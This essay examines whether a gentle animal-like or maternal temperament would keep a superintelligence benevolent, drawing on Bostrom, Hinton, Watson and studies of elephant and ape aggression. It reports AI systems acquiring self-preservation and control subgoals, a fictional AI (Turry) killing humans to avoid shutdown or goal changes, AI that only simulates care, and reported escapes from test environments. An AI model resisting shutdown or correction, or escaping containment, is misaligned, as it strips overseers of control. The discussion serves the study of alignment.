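# Whether a gentle temperament would make a superintelligence benevolent

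## The question and the steps of the argument

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) occasionally use a thought experiment about a gentle dog. The dog has lived with a family for years, has never bitten anyone and lets the children pull its ears. Then it somehow becomes more intelligent than any person. The question is whether its owner should be afraid of it. Nell Watson, whose essay *From HAL to Pal* uses a golden retriever, thinks the dog might do harm by accident but would most likely mean well. Treder (2009), in *Making Dogs Smarter Than Humans*, jokingly suggested giving the first superhuman intelligence to a dog, because people have spent thousands of years breeding dogs for devotion.

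The dog is an analogy for AI. If a mild character in a weak agent is good evidence of how it would behave when strong, then developers might make very powerful AI safe by giving it such a character early and preserving it. Sceptics reply that intelligence and values are independent, and that an animal's mildness is little evidence of what it would do with great power. The owner has only seen her dog with a dog's limited power. She fills its bowl, it cannot open the front door, and it has little to gain by hurting her.

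### The terms

Here, an agent is anything that acts to bring something about, whether a person, an animal or a machine. Its temperament is the stable style of reacting that it shows in its behaviour, such as calm, timid, sociable or aggressive. For example, when a train doesn't come, one colleague shrugs and another fumes, and each reacts in much the same way the next time. Tameness is narrower and means low fear of people and low aggression towards them. A cow that lets a stranger walk up and scratch its head is tame, whether or not it cares what happens to the stranger.

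Aggression takes two forms. Reactive aggression is an angry attack in response to a threat or frustration, as when a driver gets out at a traffic light and punches a man who cut in front of him. Planned aggression, which psychologists also call proactive aggression, is a deliberate attack in pursuit of an aim, as when a mugger picks a quiet street and waits. A calm temperament makes reactive aggression less likely, but it does not obviously prevent planned aggression and may even make a mugger more effective.

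Benevolence means wanting others to fare well for their own sake, and acting on that want. A woman who secretly pays her neighbour's heating bill is benevolent if her aim is the neighbour's comfort. A landlord who pays the same bill to stop the pipes from freezing is not, though the flat is just as warm. The woman has the neighbour's comfort as a final goal, something wanted for its own sake, while the landlord has a warm flat as an instrumental goal, something wanted because it helps to get something else. Instrumental goals need no strong feeling behind them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one in, but people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of much else they want.

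Intelligence here means the ability to find and carry out means to one's goals. A burglar who watches a house for a week and leaves no trace is intelligent in this sense, as is the detective who catches him. Bostrom uses the word in much the same way, for skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. Many people use it more widely, to include wisdom or good judgment about what is worth wanting. That wider use makes a very intelligent agent good almost by definition, so it leaves no interesting question about whether a superintelligence would be benevolent.

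A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. A pocket calculator does not qualify because it exceeds people only at arithmetic. Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, illustrates the gap by comparing chimpanzees with people. A chimpanzee can learn what a skyscraper looks like, but it can never understand that somebody built it.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant lawyer may work for a charity or a crime syndicate. Bostrom says "more or less" to allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He means the thesis as a claim about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are, and he adds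 that a possible combination may be hard to build.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. For example, a woman who wants to sail round the world and another who wants to endow a hospital both need money. Bostrom also includes better technology and sharper thinking among these means. His claim covers many agents in a wide range of situations, but it allows for exceptions, such as when a resource isn't worth the effort of getting it or when rivals already hold it.

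The last term, goal preservation, is an agent's reason to keep its present final goals, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them, however pleasant his life would be afterwards. Bostrom, who calls this "goal-content integrity", points out that people sometimes change their goals knowingly. A couple who do not currently like children much may decide to have one, expecting that they will come to value it for its own sake. The reason to preserve a goal applies to kind goals as much as to cruel ones, so it can help the dog's defenders as well as their critics.

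### Two claims about intelligence and kindness

People discussing the clever dog often confuse the claim that intelligence makes an agent kind with the claim that an agent that is already kind stays kind when it becomes intelligent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, once believed that intelligence brings kindness. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he recalls two reasons he believed this as a young man. He had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking hard, and he noticed that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. This suggested to him that a superintelligence would have a "supermorality" to match. He now thinks he was mistaken. The chimpanzee example shows at most that some moral reasoning requires intelligence. It doesn't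 show that intelligence is enough to make someone moral, since a burglar can understand the Prisoner's Dilemma too.

If intelligence did bring kindness, the dog's gentleness would hardly matter, and a crocodile would make as good a superintelligence as a retriever. Anyone who rests their hopes on the retriever in particular is relying on the claim that a kind animal would stay kind as it became more intelligent. That claim gives no reason to expect a crocodile to become kind.

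The difference matters because a good objection to one claim may not apply to the other. Urban asks his readers to imagine a tarantula made far more intelligent than a human. He sees no reason why it would acquire empathy, humour or love, and expects that it would be extremely clever but still fundamentally a spider. This has some force against the idea that intelligence brings kindness. But by the same reasoning, a superintelligent retriever would still fundamentally be a retriever, which is what the dog's defenders claim. Similarly, under the orthogonality thesis, great intelligence doesn't have to come with kind goals, but it can.

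None of this shows that kindness would survive. The nearest case that Bostrom discusses is a digital copy of a human brain. He thinks such a copy might keep some of the person's motives even after being enhanced to superintelligence, but he urges caution because the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them. The same worry applies to the dog, because making it more intelligent would mean changing its brain a great deal, and that might change its affections too.

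### A friendly manner and a good effect

"Friendly" ordinarily describes a warm manner, but in the phrase "Friendly AI" it describes the AI's effect on people. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the phrase for AI that acts in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. He added that it implied no particular inner design, such as a copy of the human instincts for friendship. Urban says more directly that the word "doesn't refer to the AI's personality", only to whether the AI has a positive impact on humanity.

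People's manner often doesn't match their effect on others. A curt surgeon may save lives, while a charming adviser may sell a widow a ruinous pension. Urban's story about a machine called Turry gives an extreme example. Turry practises its handwriting on a card that reads "We love our customers". While it is weak it harms nobody, so it counts as Friendly AI. When it becomes superintelligent, it kills every human being, because people might switch it off or alter its goal and because their atoms are useful. It then covers the earth with stacks of the same affectionate card. Its final goal, to write and test as many notes as it can and to get better at it, never changes. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real machines, but it describes a case in which a machine was harmless only because it was weak, and an observer could have learned nothing about its goal from its harmlessness.

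Urban expects the superintelligent spider to remain a spider, but he expects Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to lose its warmth quickly if it ever became superintelligent by teaching itself. These predictions are consistent only if Siri's warmth was never one of its goals. So the dog's owner, who has years of evidence about the dog's manner and its effects, still needs to know what the dog wants.

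Even a good motive may not be enough. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle grants that children and wild animals have natural dispositions towards qualities such as courage and self-control. But he says that without reason these dispositions do harm, just as a strong body that moves without sight stumbles badly. Natural virtue becomes virtue in the strict sense when it is combined with understanding. By understanding he means prudence, which he thinks nobody can have without moral virtue. He distinguishes prudence from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever aim one happens to have. Intelligence in the narrow sense of skill in finding means is much closer to cleverness, so a dog that gained only this kind of intelligence would still lack the prudence that Aristotle says natural virtue needs.

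### The four steps, and a further one for machines

The case for trusting the dog needs four steps:

1. The animal's mild behaviour shows a stable disposition.
2. That disposition includes concern for others, people among them.
3. The concern survives a large rise in intelligence.
4. The concern still governs what the agent does once it has new powers.

Mild behaviour can have causes other than a mild disposition. A dog may be mild because it is well fed, old or afraid of punishment. To rule these causes out, an observer has to watch the same animal in many settings, including when it is hungry, in pain, among strangers or away from its owner, and find out how far breeding and rearing fix the trait. Studies of animal behaviour and records of injuries caused by supposedly gentle animals are relevant here. The observer also has to identify which form of aggression is missing, because an animal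 that never loses its temper may still hunt.

An animal could pass all these tests without caring about anyone, because tameness requires only low fear and hostility. Treder praises dogs as loyal, trustworthy and obedient, but a servant could have all those qualities without wishing his master well. Experiments that test for concern must ensure that helping brings the animal no food, praise or company. They also need to vary who is in trouble, because a dog that would risk its life for its family may be indifferent to strangers, and a superintelligence would affect a great many strangers.

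The evidence on whether concern for others survives a rise in intelligence must be indirect, because no animal has ever become superintelligent. We can compare more intelligent people with less intelligent ones, and humans with less intelligent related species. Philosophers have also argued over whether understanding the world better can change what an agent ultimately wants. Goal preservation gives a benevolent agent a reason to guard its benevolence, but the agent can act on that reason only once it understands what is happening to it and has some control over the process. A dog halfway through its transformation may lack both that understanding and that control.

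An agent can also keep its concern for others but act on it less. A man who inherits a fortune may be as fond of his old friends as ever and still see less of them, because he now has other things to do. A superintelligence would have options that no dog has had to weigh against its owner's welfare, and instrumental convergence suggests that gaining resources and avoiding interference would be among the attractive ones. One source of evidence is how people have behaved after gaining power over others. Another is reasoning about incentives, as in Bostrom's warning that an agent that cooperates because doing so serves its goal will stop once it expects to achieve more of that goal by other means.

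Each step assumes the earlier ones, so modest doubts about each add up. For illustration, if each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, all four together have about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). If a step failed, the owner would lose one reason to trust the dog, but this would not show that the dog was dangerous. The owner might also have other reasons to trust it, such as a way to reverse the change.

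To apply to AI, the argument must also extend from gentle animals to machines with a gentle manner. In *From HAL to Pal*, Watson imagines an AI with a modest intellect and doglike emotions, whose makers keep its disposition benign as its abilities grow. Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023) suggests how machines might acquire such a disposition without anyone designing it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's.) People supported the breeding of friendly dogs and mostly put down the nastier ones or kept them away from children. Similarly, users will recommend the chatbots that please them, companies will market those chatbots, and they will spread.

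This process selects for success in making people fond of a chatbot. It would favour real concern for users only so far as that concern wins them over, and Marginal Revolution itself introduces dogs, along with babies, as creatures that already manipulate humans. Bostrom gives a separate reason to expect less of machines than of animals. Even an intelligent alien would have evolved, and would probably have some familiar motives, such as protecting its offspring or, in a social species, loyalty to its group. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. However, the people who train a machine can choose what it learns from far more freely than any breeder could with puppies. Evidence from animals cannot settle which of these differences matters more. That requires evidence about how developers train AI models and what the models do when a friendly manner conflicts with some other aim.

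## Why gentle animals are thought to make safe superintelligences

People who hope that a kind creature would become a kind superintelligence reason from different creatures. Nell Watson reasons from a dog, a participant in an online discussion from elephants, the researchers Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay from mammals in general, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, from human mothers. Their versions of the argument rely on different steps, so a fact that weakens one may not affect another.

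### From wolves to retrievers

Watson's confidence in the golden retriever comes from the history of dog domestication. Wolves are cunning predators that can easily kill a person, but by Watson's account, people began turning them into loyal protectors somewhere between 15,000 and more than 30,000 years ago. They first tamed wolves by using the animals' instinct to follow a pack leader to make them follow a human. Over many generations, they then domesticated the species through selective breeding and what Watson calls "epigenetic conditioning", meaning lasting changes in how genes work rather than in the genes themselves. Watson likens the early wolf to a "toddler AGI" and is hopeful because people with stone tools tamed it.

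In *From HAL to Pal*, Watson hopes to do something similar with an AI "doggy". Besides emotions, it would have an imitation of mammals' basic drives, such as the desire for food. Watson thinks conditioning can temper these drives but nobody can extinguish them. Limiting what the machine could do during training would reduce the risk of accidents, and its makers "could presumably maintain" its benign disposition as its abilities grew.

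The history of dogs is good evidence for the first step of the argument, that mild behaviour reflects a stable disposition. A trait that breeding has fixed over thousands of years does not depend on whether the dog is hungry. For the second step, that the disposition includes concern for others, Watson points out that dogs miss people who are away, and seem ashamed and anxious for forgiveness when scolded. These are signs of attachment and a wish for approval, but a dog could have both without wanting its owner to fare well, just as a child who dreads a scolding may not be kind.

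The domestication of wolves is much weaker evidence for the third step, that concern survives a large rise in intelligence. Dogs never became cleverer than their breeders, who could always drive off or kill an animal that turned on them. Domestication changed the animals' character while their power over people stayed low, so it shows only that people can live safely with the descendants of a dangerous animal once its character has changed. For a superintelligent retriever to be safe, its character would also have to stay the same as its power grew, which Watson assumes with the word "presumably".

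Watson may also give people too much credit for the change. Erin Hecht, who studies dogs' brains, said in Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: Why we love dogs* (2026) that dogs probably domesticated themselves, though nobody knows for sure. On this account, some wolves hung around human settlements, and those that were less afraid of people, and could make people less afraid of them, survived better. Watson accepts that wolves may have approached people first. But an animal that gets scraps because it looks safe will get them whether or not it cares about people.

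Watson could answer that breeding later went well beyond this. People have used dogs as guides, guards and rescuers, and a dog that only looked safe would soon fail at those jobs. David Shapiro, who writes the newsletter daveshap, extends the analogy to today's AI. He compares the market to a breeder, with selection happening through the small choices that hundreds of millions of users make every day. How well this works depends on whether users can tell a good AI from a charming one, as shepherds can with dogs.

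### Elephants and whales

The proposal about elephants came up in a discussion of brain emulation, scanning a brain in fine detail and running a copy on a computer. Some people hope that emulations of human brains would be safer than other kinds of AI because they would inherit human values. *Superintelligence 27*, a March 2015 discussion thread from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarised two doubts. A copy might be good enough to do useful work but not faithful enough to keep the person's values. And humans are often "not that nice", so even a faithful copy might be a poor starting point.

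One participant responded to the second doubt by suggesting elephants and some whales. The participant argued that part of the danger in copying people comes from our past as meat-eaters, hunters and warriors. Elephants are very intelligent, but they eat only plants and do not hunt or make war.

The elephant has one advantage over the retriever. Dogs descend from hunters, and many that are gentle with children will still kill a rabbit. Elephants have no inherited habit of killing for food, so a copy of an elephant's brain should lack one important source of planned aggression, however clever the copy became. This supports the first step, because the elephant's restraint comes from how it feeds and doesn't depend on its mood. It doesn't support the second, since an animal can leave others alone without caring what happens to them. Animals also attack for reasons other than hunting, and another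 participant objected that elephants kill hundreds of people a year, if not thousands.

Participants in the thread also disagreed about how intelligent elephants are, which bears on the third step. One said that they are not very intelligent by human standards. Another, guessing from memory, said an elephant's cortex has about a third as many neurons as a human's, close to a chimpanzee's count, and attributed much of the gap between adult humans and elephants to human culture and education. If that is right, an emulated elephant might need a great deal of teaching and relatively little rewiring. But its teachers would be humans, who hunt and make war. If elephants are much less intelligent than that, engineers would have to alter the copied brain heavily, and according to the thread's summary of Bostrom, people have less idea how modified emulations would behave. A human brain would need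 less alteration to reach the same level, so choosing an elephant avoids some human vices but requires a larger and less predictable change.

### Whether a clever mammal would stay a mammal

Tim Urban's superintelligent tarantula usually serves as a warning. In Wait But Why, he leads up to it with a guinea pig. If someone handed him one and promised that it wouldn't bite, he would be amused. If they handed him a tarantula with the same promise, he would yell, drop it and run out of the room. Neither animal is dangerous, so he concludes that he reacts differently because the guinea pig is more similar to him. To test this, he imagines two guinea pigs, one with the mind of a tarantula. He would be much less comfortable holding that one, even if he knew that neither would hurt him.

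Urban then makes the spider superintelligent and says that it would remain a spider at its core. This may mean only that intelligence does not add feelings such as empathy. If so, it does not show that a superintelligent guinea pig would stay gentle, because a change that adds no feelings may still remove some. Similarly, a busy legal career can leave a musician with little time or taste for music, even though studying law gives nobody a love of it.

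Urban's wording suggests a stronger claim, that the spider's core motives would stay the same. He says that humans feel empathy because evolution built it into them, and evolution also built the guinea pig's feelings. By his reasoning, a superintelligent mammal should keep its mammalian feelings, as the third step requires. But he gets this result by imagining a spider with more intelligence and nothing else changed, and nobody knows how to change a real brain in only that way.

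Keeping its feelings would not make the guinea pig safe either. Guinea pigs are prey animals and tend to be frightened of large creatures. A superintelligent one that still feared us could act against us. Urban himself thinks animals treat even fewer things as sacred than people do when they pursue their goals.

His example also shows that comfort has little to do with danger, since he stipulated that both animals were harmless and still trusted only one of them. People who would trust a clever retriever sooner than a clever crocodile may be feeling the same kinship. Kinship could still count as evidence if animals with brains like ours tend to have feelings like ours, and research on mammalian emotion gives some reason to think they do.

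### The emotions that mammals share

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three parts: the values of mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. For the mammalian part they draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that all mammals share:

- **Seeking** drives exploration, such as the search for food.
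- **Rage** directs an animal against a specific threat.
- **Fear** first freezes an animal and may then make it flee.
- **Lust** drives courtship and reproduction.
- **Care** produces tenderness towards loved ones, especially offspring.
- **Panic or grief** is the pain of separation, as when a young animal loses its mother.
- **Play** builds friendships and teaches skills.

These systems depend mostly on old regions deep in the brain, beneath the cortex that does much of our thinking. Panksepp observes that living species differ more in their higher cortical abilities than in these deeper regions. This is the best support any of these writers offers for the third step. Evolution has combined very different levels of intelligence with a similar emotional base. Rats and humans both look after their young, for example, so great intelligence doesn't have to eliminate care.

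As our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years, natural selection kept restoring maternal care, because mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. An engineer who raised a dog's intelligence in a month would have no such process to preserve the dog's affections.

Sarma and Hay accept the orthogonality thesis, but they distinguish "anthropomorphic bias", the assumption that any AI will resemble people, from "anthropomorphic design", the choice to build a particular AI that shares important features with the human mind. The thesis is a reason to avoid the bias, but it does not rule out the design, which is their approach. By the same reasoning, someone could sensibly try to build a doglike superintelligence, even though it would be a mistake to expect an arbitrary one to be doglike.

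Their own plan is to build an AI that starts with a rough and uncertain idea of human values and improves it by watching what people do, rather than to enlarge an animal's mind. They give the example of a household robot that cooks the family pet because it knows that the animal is nutritious but not that the family loves it. An AI that began with some knowledge of mammalian emotion would already expect attachment to matter, so it could learn from fewer examples and make fewer terrible mistakes while learning.

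Sarma and Hay's proposal leaves it unclear whether the AI would only know about mammalian emotions or also have something like them. If it only knew about them, as a vet can understand a horse's fear without being afraid, its good conduct would come from its aim of serving people, and a gentle temperament would contribute nothing. But Sarma and Hay also write of an AI built around "a core mammalian goal structure", which sounds more like an AI with drives of its own. Such an AI would have rage and fear as well as care, and its care might go mainly to its own offspring or group. Fear would also give it an innate desire to protect itself, which violates a principle they cite from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The AI's designers would therefore have to keep some mammalian traits and leave out others.

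### A mother's care

Hinton wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it cares about people even when it is much more intelligent than they are. He won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers. He presented his idea at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, in a speech that Egan reported for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton argued that any clever AI agent will soon acquire the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control, a form of instrumental convergence. He said attempts to keep such an agent submissive will fail, because it will control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. A mother and her baby, he said, are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent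 one.

In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton tells the publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao that this control works because a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying. He adds that this response took a lot of evolution and that "a lot is built into the mother". The baby can therefore get what it needs without outwitting its mother. It only has to send a signal she already cares about, and her greater intelligence makes her better at working out what it needs.

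Hinton's example improves on the retriever because a mother has almost complete power over her baby and usually uses it for the baby's good, whereas a dog is kind to people who have power over it. This is evidence for the fourth step, that concern can govern what an agent does when it is the stronger party. Her concern is also for the baby itself, as the second step requires. Hinton supported the third step with a version of goal preservation, arguing that most superintelligent mothers would not want to lose their maternal instinct because they would not want us to die.

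He has since sounded less sure about this. At the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). This doubt is compatible with his earlier claim. A mother who would never choose to stop loving her child might still lose that love through a botched brain operation, and an AI could similarly lose its protective drive by making a mistake when it rewrote itself. His earlier claim also covered only "most" of the AI mothers, and if there were many, the few that dropped the instinct might be enough to cause a disaster.

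Hinton doesn't think present AI has such an instinct. He has compared it to a cute tiger cub (Rogelberg 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*) and said people should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The comparison is an argument against trusting a machine because it has been mild so far. In September 2026 he said the main concern of AI systems at present is to achieve whatever goal people give them, not our well-being (quoted in Ma 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

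### Objections to the maternal model

Dogs are probably another model, besides the mother and baby. Marginal Revolution lists both dogs and babies among the creatures that steer more intelligent humans, and notes that people buy dogs clothes, toys and advanced surgery. This supports Hinton, since it suggests that affection can lead the strong to treat the weak well. But the owner still decides where the dog lives and whether it has puppies. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Jones (2026) describes his two dogs as happy, well fed and free of chores, and recalls that their ancestors were wolves who hunted and took risks. He uses them to consider what we might gain and lose if AI domesticated us.

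The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised a related objection, telling CNN that Hinton's maternal model was the wrong way to frame the problem and calling for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A good mother prepares her child to live independently, but in Hinton's model humanity might always depend on AI. Hinton could reply that independence is no longer possible, since he also said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

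That reply works only if people cannot keep a superintelligence under control as a tool. When Li and Hinton spoke at the same conference a year later, she still called AI a tool. Andrew Ng, who once led Google Brain, objected there to talk of generative AI as a new species that could seize control from people. Hinton pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had escaped the closed environments where companies were testing them, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. Those escapes are evidence that control is already imperfect, but they don't show that a maternal instinct would work better.

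Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now heads the AI company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it. This might avoid treating people as infants. But partners usually cooperate because each has something to offer, and a superintelligence might need very little from us. Unless the superintelligence also cared about its partners, Shear's approach would be weakest in the situation that worries Hinton most.

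Other critics question whether maternal care is instinctive. Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many women do not bond with their babies immediately and that mothers often learn the attachment over time. Hinton's argument can still hold, because it depends only on many mothers coming to care deeply, however that happens. He had himself mentioned that mothers face social pressure to look after their babies. But if a mother's care depends partly on months of close contact and on social pressure, it is harder to engineer, because developers cannot copy it by installing a single drive and there may be nobody whose opinion matters to a superintelligence.

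The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, draws on his argument to conclude that a machine could at best simulate caring, which would guarantee nothing once its incentives changed. The lack of hormones may not matter much, because benevolence, as defined here, requires an agent to want others to fare well and to act on it, and a machine might be able to do that without oxytocin. The point about incentives is more serious, because a machine that had learned only to act like a mother could stop when it no longer benefited from doing so, and until then it might look exactly like one that cared.

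Boran also calls the metaphor sexist, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Hinton could answer much of this objection by speaking of parents instead of mothers. But that would not answer Boran's further complaint that the few companies building these systems would decide what the machine parent cared about and whose interests came first.

### Finding a disposition or building one

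The retriever's owner starts with a disposition that already exists. She has known the dog for years and could test it further before anyone altered its brain. Nearly all the remaining risk lies in how greater intelligence, and the power that came with it, would change the dog. Hinton has no existing disposition to observe. Somebody would first have to create the concern, and he admits that it isn't clear to him how to do that technically. They would then have to check that it was real concern and not a good imitation.

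One advantage of building a disposition is that developers can choose whom it makes the system care about. Evolution attached dogs to their companions and mothers to their own children. A mother may love her baby and care little about a stranger's, or even harm a stranger to protect her own. A superintelligence with that instinct would be safe only for the people it regarded as its children. Developers could try to make it care about everyone, but ordinary motherhood is a poor model for that.

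The difference also determines which evidence counts against each argument. If supposedly gentle animals turn out to attack people when frightened or in pain, that weakens the case for the retriever and the elephant but barely affects Hinton's argument, which never relied on a mild animal. If developers train AI to be warm and find that it is pursuing something else underneath, that casts serious doubt on both Hinton's plan and Watson's plan for machines. Somebody would have to build into the AI "doggy" the good nature that a retriever already has, so Watson would face Hinton's problem before the question of whether that good nature lasts.

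## How gentle and tame animals behave

People who hope that a retriever or an elephant would make a benevolent superintelligence assume that the animal already has the good nature they want to preserve. Biologists have watched such animals for decades, and their records provide evidence on the first two steps of the argument, which are that mild behaviour shows a stable disposition and that this disposition includes concern for others. Elephants, bonobos and dolphins are a fair test among wild animals because all three are clever and have a reputation for kindness. Foxes are useful because researchers in Siberia bred them for tameness alone and recorded the results.

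### Elephants and the people they kill

In an online discussion about copying an elephant's brain, one participant objected that elephants kill hundreds or thousands of people a year. The same participant believed that no more than 30,000 elephants were alive, which would make the average elephant very dangerous.

The death toll is about right. According to *Human-Animal Conflict* (2025), from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, elephants killed 595 people in India in 2019–20 and 629 in 2023–24. Over five years, elephants killed an average of 574 people a year, while tigers killed about 76. In Sri Lanka, encounters with elephants have killed an average of 138 people a year since 2019, according to *In Sri Lanka, human-elephant conflict takes deadly toll*, a Reuters report published by KSL. These two countries alone account for about 700 deaths a year.

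The population figure is too low by a factor of more than ten. IUCN's *DNA methods help uncover further African Forest Elephants* (2025) puts the number of African forest elephants at about 135,690. Mongabay's *More people, farms, and drought could mean more elephant conflict* (2026) puts the number of savanna elephants, a separate species, at almost 300,000 in southern Africa alone. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian cites a 2016 estimate of about 415,000 elephants of both species across the continent, with perhaps another 117,000 to 135,000 in areas that nobody had surveyed systematically. The participant may have remembered a figure for India, where official counts at the time were near 30,000.

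With the correct population figure, the average elephant is much less dangerous than the objection implied, but it is still dangerous. Sri Lanka has an estimated 7,451 wild elephants, so elephants there kill one person a year for every 54 elephants. The world's homicide rate is about six per 100,000 people, so a Sri Lankan elephant is roughly 300 times as likely as a human to kill somebody in a given year. India's recent official surveys counted about 22,000 wild elephants and 3,700 tigers. Based on those counts, an Indian elephant kills people about as often as an Indian tiger does, though elephants spend more time near farms.

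Elephants usually kill people in conflicts over food, and do not eat them. The Sri Lankan wildlife officer Dewagiri Mudiyanselage Thilakaratne Bandara told Reuters that an elephant came into his garden to eat mangoes, broke his leg and trampled his wife, who lost a leg. Bandara does not blame the animal, which he says was hungry because people had cleared its forest. He remembers that his village did not have this problem twenty years ago, when large forests still stood across the reservoir. Mongabay describes a study that predicts similar conflicts in southern Africa as farms spread and protected areas become drier.

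An elephant has no hunter's motive, but it weighs several tonnes and can still harm people when it is hungry or startled. Sri Lanka's elephants now meet people more often than they did twenty years ago, though their temperament has presumably changed little. A villager who called them gentle when the forests were large was partly describing how rarely elephants and people met.

### The young bulls of Pilanesberg

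In the 1990s, rangers in Pilanesberg National Park in South Africa began to find white rhinoceroses dead of tusk wounds. The Mail & Guardian reports 20 carcasses in 1994, most from a two-month period, and another 20 in 1996. In 1997, somebody caught a young male elephant killing a rhino. *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park* (Slotow, Balfour and Howison, 2001) puts the total at up to 50 between 1992 and 1997.

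The elephants that killed the rhinos were males aged 17 to 25. Managers of Kruger National Park had culled their families, and the orphans grew up in Pilanesberg without any mature bulls. They were coming into musth, a state of raised hormones and aggression in which bulls compete for mates. Bulls normally first enter musth at about 28, but these did so from the age of 18. In early 1998, managers brought in six older bulls, aged up to 35. Slotow and others reported in *Nature* in 2000 that the older bulls suppressed the young males' musth and the killing stopped.

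A second park, Hluhluwe-Umfolozi, had also restocked with young orphans from Kruger and had the same problem. By October 2001, its elephants had killed 58 white and five black rhinos, including 21 in the second half of 1999. Managers introduced ten older bulls in May 2000, and elephants killed only two rhinos between September 2000 and October 2001.

Neither park kept a comparable herd without older bulls, so these were not controlled experiments. Pilanesberg's managers had also been shooting bulls found near the carcasses, but Slotow and colleagues say each shooting stopped the deaths only until the next young male matured. The older bulls seem to have made the lasting difference. The surviving young males were still orphans of a cull, so early trauma alone cannot explain the killings.

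This is a problem for the first step. A normal young bull elephant's mildness depends partly on the presence of bigger bulls, even though it looks like a fixed part of his character. An elephant that became superintelligent would have no bull more powerful than itself.

The evidence for kindness in elephants is also good. *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) reassure others in distress* (2014), by Joshua Plotnik and Frans de Waal, describes 26 captive elephants in Thailand. When one became upset, others came over, touched it with their trunks and called softly, more often than they did in calm comparison periods. In Kenya, Iain Douglas-Hamilton and colleagues (2006) described the last hours of Eleanor, a matriarch who had collapsed. Grace, the matriarch of a different family, used her tusks to lift Eleanor back onto her feet and tried to keep her standing.

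An elephant that soothes a companion may also be calming itself, since a frightened herd is unpleasant to live in. That explanation fits Grace less well, because she could have walked away with her own family. Her behaviour is consistent with concern for others, though we can't tell from one case how common such behaviour is. Both reports describe elephants helping other elephants, but for the argument to hold, elephants must also care about people.

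### Bonobos squabble often and do not kill

Bonobos are apes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. Popular accounts present bonobos as peaceful and chimpanzees as warlike. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, tested this by following one adult male at a time and recording every attack, charge or chase he took part in. They studied three bonobo communities at Kokolopori and two chimpanzee communities at Gombe in Tanzania.

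| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Males followed | 12 | 14 |
| Hours of observation | 2,047 | 7,309 |
| Aggressive acts involving the male | 521 | 654 |
| Median acts per hour | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| Median acts per hour with physical contact | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| His acts of aggression towards females | 16 | 211 |
| Share of his aggression in which he had male allies | 1.0% | 13.2% |

A typical male bonobo was involved in an aggressive incident about once every four hours, and a typical male chimpanzee about once every twelve. The overall rate was 2.8 times as high in bonobos, and the rate of incidents with physical contact was 3.0 times as high. In both species, males that made more physical attacks mated more often with females likely to be fertile.

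Yet nobody has confirmed a case of a wild bonobo killing another, whereas chimpanzees kill both strangers and companions. The anthropologist Brian Hare told The New York Times, when asked about the new findings, that "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't" (Zimmer 2024). The largest known chimpanzee community had split into two groups by 2018. Over the next six years, researchers documented attacks by one group on seven adult males and 17 infants of the other, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). The victims had once belonged to the same community as their attackers.

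The threefold difference may not hold for the two species in general. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, studied 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the species. Groups varied so much that two of the three most aggressive were bonobo groups, as were two of the three least aggressive. They cite another comparison in the wild that found more physical aggression among male chimpanzees than among male bonobos. Zoo groups never meet rival groups, so the zoo study doesn't cover the raids in which chimpanzees kill. Across all this work, an ape's everyday squabbling is a poor guide to whether it kills.

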